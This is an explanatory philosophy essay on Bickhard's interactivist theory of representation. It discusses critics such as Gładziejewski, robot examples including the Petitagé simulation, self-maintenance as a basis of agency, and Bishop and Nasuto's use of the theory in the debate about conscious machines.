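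Gładziejewski imagines two robots whose networks contain no representations, and gives each a feedback signal that registers when its actions are failing. One uses the signal to correct its current action, and the other to change its network for the future. He thinks that neither represents anything, because each has detected only a practical failure. But as he describes them, the robots do not anticipate outcomes either. He could test his view better with a robot that does, like the one with the wheel counter. He would probably deny that it represents anything, because it contains nothing like a map.

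### Adding correspondence back

Gładziejewski illustrates his remedy with three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, another follows a trail of little red balls, and the third uses a map. All three have something to guide them, but only the map is a representation, because the walker's success depends on whether the map's layout matches the city's. He therefore proposes a two-factor theory. A representation guides action, and it succeeds in doing so because its structure is similar to that of what it represents, so covariation alone is not enough.

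His example from cognitive science is Rick Grush's theory that the brain contains an emulator, a working model of the body's muscles and skeleton. The emulator predicts the results of a movement, and the brain compares this prediction with the feedback. Gładziejewski accepts that finding a mismatch may count as detecting a representational error. This is very close to Bickhard's check of an anticipation against an outcome, except that in Grush's theory the anticipation comes from a model that resembles the body. Stojanov and Bickhard (2004), in *Representation*, had already questioned how Grush could account for the normativity of emulators, meaning that they can be right or wrong.

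Bickhard rejects the added factor, and in 2016 he repeated that his theory is not one of structural similarity. The 2004 chapter gives a reason, using Cummins's example of a toy car steered through a maze by a slotted card. The card is correct only if we assume the car is supposed to get through. If the car's goal were to hit the wall at a certain point, the same card would be wrong. The car has no such goals, so Bickhard says the observer supplies the standard of correctness. This is a good objection to similarity on its own, but a weaker one against Gładziejewski, who also requires that the structure guide the agent's own actions.

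Defenders of interactivism have replied that Gładziejewski begs the question. They say he adopts Ramsey's idea of what a representation has to be like, although interactivists argue that nothing of that kind could work, and then faults their theory for not fitting it. This seems right about the comparison with maps, which will persuade only readers who already think of representations as map-like. But it doesn't answer the demand that calling something a representation should help explain something, which anyone can make without accepting Ramsey's framework.

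Bickhard and Gładziejewski may be closer on complex cases than on simple ones. If a child's anticipations about her block form a web, and they succeed because the web's connections match the ways the block can turn, the web might well pass Gładziejewski's test, whether or not Bickhard would accept that reason. The robot's single anticipation of 40 counts has no comparable structure. Bickhard would call it a primitive representation, but Gładziejewski would probably say that the robot merely has a number to compare with its counter.

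## What the paper says about robots, and how autonomy research used the theory

The robot with the wheel counter is hypothetical, but Bickhard thinks real robots already contain the same kind of anticipations, regardless of what their builders say about representation.

In the 2000 paper, Bickhard calls representation "metaphysically impossible in passive systems", meaning systems that receive inputs but never act on their surroundings. Systems that act have to select their actions, and he expects all but the simplest to do so by anticipating outcomes. He holds that this applies equally to artificial and natural agents. He therefore expects people who build robots to keep producing interactive representations, whether or not they know it, and reports that they do.

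### Systems that only watch

A machine with no outputs can still anticipate something falsely and detect the error. Such a machine could do nothing but watch a traffic light. When the light has been red for thirty seconds, the machine anticipates that its input will now put it in the internal state that green light produces. If the light stays red, the machine registers the mismatch and changes its waiting time from thirty seconds to forty.

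It is not clear why Bickhard should deny that this machine represents something. He treats pure input processing as a limiting case of interaction, one without outputs, and allows that such a system "can still have indicated internal outcomes". He could reply that a machine with nothing to choose has no use for its anticipations. But this machine uses them to learn, and in *Robots and Representations* Bickhard ties learning to anticipation: "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned." His arguments count against a passive system that merely sorts its inputs, but they don't show that a passive system could never represent anything.

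### Whether every agent has to anticipate

Bickhard says that the action selection problem and its "obvious solution" are both unavoidable. Everyone who builds a robot faces the problem, but they may not need that solution. Bickhard argues that triggers are not enough because agents meet novel combinations of inputs and internal conditions. But a trigger can generalise. A neural network that steers a car from camera images also meets images it was not trained on, and it can still steer well if it responds to them as it did to similar ones. Beer's simulated agent, which has no obvious anticipation of outcomes, may be another example.

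In *Robots and Representations* Bickhard is more careful, saying only that selecting actions "in the general case" requires anticipating their consequences. This allows for robots that manage well without anticipating anything, so someone has to look inside a given robot to find out whether it represents.

### The complaint about robotics

Bickhard's 2000 paper covers existing research in a few sentences, mostly citations, and doesn't examine how any robot works. He says many researchers on autonomous agents are dissatisfied with the usual conceptions of representation, and some, including Beer and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reject representation entirely. Bickhard thinks they reject too much, because only the idea of representation as correspondence has failed. Clark and the AI researchers Rolf Pfeifer, Paul Verschure and Erich Prem look for a new account of representation, but Bickhard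 says, without explaining why, that most such proposals "ultimately do not escape the basic problems".

In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard says the most common mistake is a leftover commitment to correspondence, which may be only implicit. Clark makes this mistake by defending classical notions of representation within robotics, and Brooks makes it by arguing against representation as though the classical notion were the only one.

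Brooks could accept this without changing his work. If his robots don't use correspondences, he was right about how they work and disagrees with Bickhard only about the word "representation". Bickhard's complaint is more substantive if the robots contain anticipations that they can check. In his 1996 conference paper, Bickhard says that some robots do have interactive representations, and cites Brooks and two articles by Cherian and Troxell. But the Brooks citation is to a contribution to a 1994 conference session in San Sebastián, and Bickhard doesn't describe any of the robots.

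### A robot that makes maps

Bickhard's 2000 list of robots includes one from Ulrich Nehmzow and Tim Smithers, who worked on building maps with self-organising networks and on recognising locations from a robot's own motor actions. A self-organising network groups similar input patterns without being given labels for the groups.

Suppose a robot of this kind follows the walls of a room and feeds its recent turns and straight runs into the network. A long run followed by a left turn activates one part of the network, and a short run followed by a right turn activates another. The network responds differently at different corners, so the robot can recognise where it is. In Bickhard's terms, this is differentiation. The robot tells the corners apart by acting as well as sensing, but it has not yet anticipated anything.

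The robot would anticipate something if the activity for one corner also indicated that following the wall would lead to the activity for the next. If someone then pushed a cupboard against the wall, the expected activity would not occur, and the robot could detect the failure. So Bickhard's claim holds for a robot that uses its map to predict where its next movements will lead, but not for one that uses the map only to locate itself. The example is also slightly awkward for him, because Gładziejewski would call a map a representation if its layout matches the room and it guides the robot.

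### Petitagé

In *Interactivist approach to representation in epigenetic agents*, Stojanov and Kulakov deliberately applied the theory to a simulated agent called Petitagé. "Epigenetic" here describes agents whose abilities develop through experience.

Petitagé moves in a two-dimensional world, one body length at a time. It has four actions (forward, backward, left and right) and an "inborn schema", which is a fixed sequence of these actions. Stojanov and Kulakov gave it a sequence of 37 actions and ran it in two environments, one with corridors and one more open. When a wall blocks the next action, the agent skips ahead to the next one it can perform. The actions it performs make up a new schema.

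In the corridors, the new schemas contain long runs of forward moves and average 19.6 actions (standard deviation 2.18). In the open environment, they average 26.9 actions (standard deviation 3.46) and contain at least as many left and right moves as forward ones. The same inborn sequence therefore turns into noticeably different behaviour in different surroundings.

Stojanov and Kulakov then compared the schemas by counting how often pieces of the shorter one occur in the longer one, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. They converted this count into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1. When they plotted the schemas in two dimensions, those from the same environment tended to lie together. The plot is rough evidence. Its "stress", which measures how badly the plotted distances fit the calculated ones, is 0.38, and a common rule of thumb counts even 0.2 as poor. They also drew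 the boundaries between the groups by hand afterwards.

This experiment shows differentiation at most. The walls leave the agent with a characteristic sequence of actions, and nothing in the agent represents walls. But the agent makes no use of the difference, because Stojanov and Kulakov sorted the sequences themselves after the runs. To use it, the agent would need what they call a pattern detector. This would monitor the flow of actions and inputs, influence the choice of actions and generate anticipations. An agent with such a detector might recognise a corridor after ten moves and anticipate that a move to the left would fail. It could then discover a side passage by finding that the anticipation was false. Stojanov and Kulakov only sketch the detector. They also left Petitagé's navigation system out of the experiment, which builds a model of the environment and seems the most likely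 place to find anticipations.

They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented a fully interactivist architecture. They find elements of one in several robots and programs, including work by Lynn Andrea Stein, whom Bickhard also cites for building a robot that anticipates interactions. This suggests that Bickhard's "precisely what we find" was optimistic, though it doesn't contradict him, since a robot could have a few primitive anticipations without the full architecture.

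### The candle flame and the bacterium

Stojanov and Kulakov also ask why an agent acts at all, and they answer with an idea that Bickhard leaves out of the 2000 paper. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn. Its heat vaporises wax and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. Bickhard calls such a system "self-maintenant" because it helps maintain the conditions it needs. But the flame can't do anything when the wax runs out.

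A bacterium can also change what it does when the sugar around it changes, by switching between swimming and tumbling. This is recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

Both are far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which means they last only as long as energy and materials flow through them. A flame goes out in a sealed box, where a rock would last indefinitely. In *Normativity*, Allen and Bickhard (2011) say their model of representation is ultimately grounded in the normativity of such systems.

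The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A process has a function for a system if it helps to keep the system in existence.
2. If the process fails, something has gone wrong for the system itself, whether or not anyone is watching.
3. Selecting actions is one of these functions, and anticipations serve it.
4. So a failed anticipation is an error for the system.

Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, sketches this chain in a footnote and says that "indication" and "anticipation" are normative notions that need such an explanation.

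### Agency built on self-maintenance

Other researchers used recursive self-maintenance to explain what an agent is. In *Towards the naturalization of agency based on an interactivist account of autonomy* (2009), Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas say an agent must be able to perceive and act on its environment on its own initiative, pursue goals, and do both with its own resources.

They begin by noting that the parts of a rock hold together, yet a rock is not an agent. In a living thing, internal processes also produce and maintain each other. They call this process closure and think it yields only reactive agency. A more capable agent also has interaction closure, meaning the results of its interactions help maintain the processes responsible for those interactions. When a fox catches a rabbit, for instance, the meal feeds the muscles it hunts with.

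An agent needs to anticipate when it can't tell immediately whether an interaction will benefit it, or when it can choose among several actions. Arnellos and colleagues draw on Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, who describe an "anticipatory time window" that can expand as an agent gets better at anticipating. A larger window gives the agent's behaviour more direction, and learning can extend the window beyond what the agent was born with. In *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order*, Hooker extends the approach to science, where people have to learn how to solve problems that they can at first specify only vaguely.

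The account seems circular. Arnellos and colleagues adopt the philosopher John Collier's view that function requires autonomy, intentionality requires function, and meaning requires intentionality, but they add that an agent needs meaning to maintain its autonomy. They can answer that agency comes in degrees, so a little autonomy supports a little meaning, which supports more autonomy. That seems plausible for evolution, but it doesn't explain how the first step happened.

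A more serious difficulty is that a representation can help an animal survive without being true. Arnellos and colleagues say that a system evaluates the content of its representations by their contribution to maintaining its autonomy. Suppose that a mouse runs from a hawk, anticipating the internal state that its burrow produces. It ends up in a drainpipe instead, which produces a quite different state, and the hawk misses it. The anticipation was false, but acting on it saved the mouse. Another mouse correctly anticipates a sweet taste from a berry, then dies because the berry is poisonous. The 2000 paper gets both cases right, because it defines an anticipation as true if the interaction would lead to the indicated outcome. Self-maintenance might still explain why it generally matters to mice that their anticipations are true.

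The 2000 paper itself contributed little to this literature. Arnellos and colleagues, like Barandiaran, instead cite Bickhard's "Autonomy, Function, and Representation", which appeared in the same journal issue as one of the articles by Christensen and Hooker. Stojanov and Kulakov list seven works by Bickhard, but not this one. Citation indexes record a few dozen citations of it. Hooker and Christensen also had some influence on Bickhard, who thanks them in the paper for "very useful discussions".

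### Whether a robot has anything at stake

The theory of self-maintenance creates a problem for what Bickhard says about robots. *Robots and Representations* claims that moderately complex robots have representations "for the robot", and the 2000 paper says much the same of any complex interactive system. Neither text requires the robot to maintain itself. But if a failed anticipation is an error only for a system that has to maintain itself, a robot that doesn't maintain itself makes no errors, and so has no representations.

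The robot with the wheel counter anticipates an outcome and checks it, but its existence doesn't depend on the result. The bacterium's existence does depend on the result of its tumbling, but it tumbles in simple response to a trigger, without anticipating an outcome.

In one footnote in *Interactivism*, Bickhard extends the evolution of representation to robots, and in another he says that the normativity of anticipations emerges in processes far from equilibrium. *Interactivism* doesn't explain how a robot could meet that second condition.

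Bickhard gave a clearer answer in an interview, reported in Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Mark Bickhard*. He said that normativity arises in systems far from equilibrium and that robots "as we currently conceive them" are not such systems. If so, the robots he cited in 2000 probably had no representations in the full sense. The article also paraphrases him as believing that this will keep robots from having normativity whatever bodies they eventually have. That is a stronger claim than his quoted words, which leave room for robots of a different kind.

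I think the interview fits better with the rest of his theory. Bickhard's objection to Cummins's example of the toy car was that an observer, not the car, supplies the standard for whether the car's card is correct. The same objection seems to apply to the robot with the wheel counter, since an engineer decided that a difference of more than 3 counts should make it back up. Bickhard could reply that the robot at least detects the difference itself, but a thermostat also detects a difference between two temperatures.

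A robot that looks for its own charging station is a harder case, because it resembles a bacterium looking for sugar. But living things continually rebuild their own bodies, and a robot that recharges itself does not. This difference is clearer than the difference in what happens when energy runs out. A starved bacterium falls apart, while a robot with a flat battery stays intact and can be charged a year later, but a dormant seed can also wait for years with almost no metabolism. And if the system is the running process and not the hardware, the robot's process does stop when the battery is empty. Whether rebuilding the body matters for agency is still in dispute. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) examines the view that agency depends on biological autonomy and that robots with bodies therefore lack it for fundamental reasons.

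### Bickhard's theory and the debate about conscious machines

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use Bickhard's theory against the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. They argue that computation is a description an observer applies to a physical process, and that consciousness depends on what the process physically is. They think the process has to maintain itself, as metabolism does. They use Bickhard's 2009 article to explain why such a system's internal states matter to the system itself.

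Bishop and Nasuto contrast living things with what they call "tin-can" robots, which have sensors, motors and a controller but no interest in their own continued existence. Their most striking example is a mobile robot that researchers controlled with a culture of living rat neurons. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but Bishop and Nasuto say the system showed no evidence of agency or understanding. They conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolic organisation of a whole organism. The example supports the claim that living tissue is not enough better than it supports the claim about metabolism, because a small culture of neurons also lacks many other things that a rat has, including most of a brain.

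They also cite recent work on *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that contracts when touched, but less often after repeated touches. It has no nervous system, and its learning consists of chemical changes to its surface receptors. This is good evidence that a cell can learn without a brain, but weaker evidence for Bickhard's account of representation, because a cell can become less sensitive to touch without anticipating the outcome of anything it does.

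Bishop and Nasuto differ from Arnellos and colleagues on whether self-maintenance comes in degrees. Bishop and Nasuto rely on a proof by the mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie that a kind of closure, in which a system's own organisation produces all of its working parts, is either complete or absent. They infer that nobody could achieve this closure by gradually adding parts to a machine, but they allow that a non-biological system with the right physical organisation might be conscious.

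They also change Bickhard's theory in two ways. They say that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system, which gives the wrong result for the two mice. They also use the theory to support a claim about consciousness, whereas Bickhard deliberately starts from action in the 2000 paper and offers no account of consciousness there. If recursive self-maintenance were sufficient for consciousness, bacteria would be conscious, because they maintain themselves recursively. If it is only necessary, something else has to explain why some self-maintaining systems are conscious and others are not.

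Bishop and Nasuto report that even some defenders of computational theories deny that large language models are cognitive agents, partly because the models lack "integrated action loops". That reason is less convincing now that language models often work as agents that run programs, read the results and change their plans. Such an agent might predict that a program will pass a test, run it, and revise it when the test fails. The agent then comes close to meeting the conditions in Bickhard's 2000 paper, provided that the prediction indicates a state of the agent itself and helps it choose what to do. By the standard he gave in the interview, however, the agent would not represent anything, because it does nothing to keep itself in existence.
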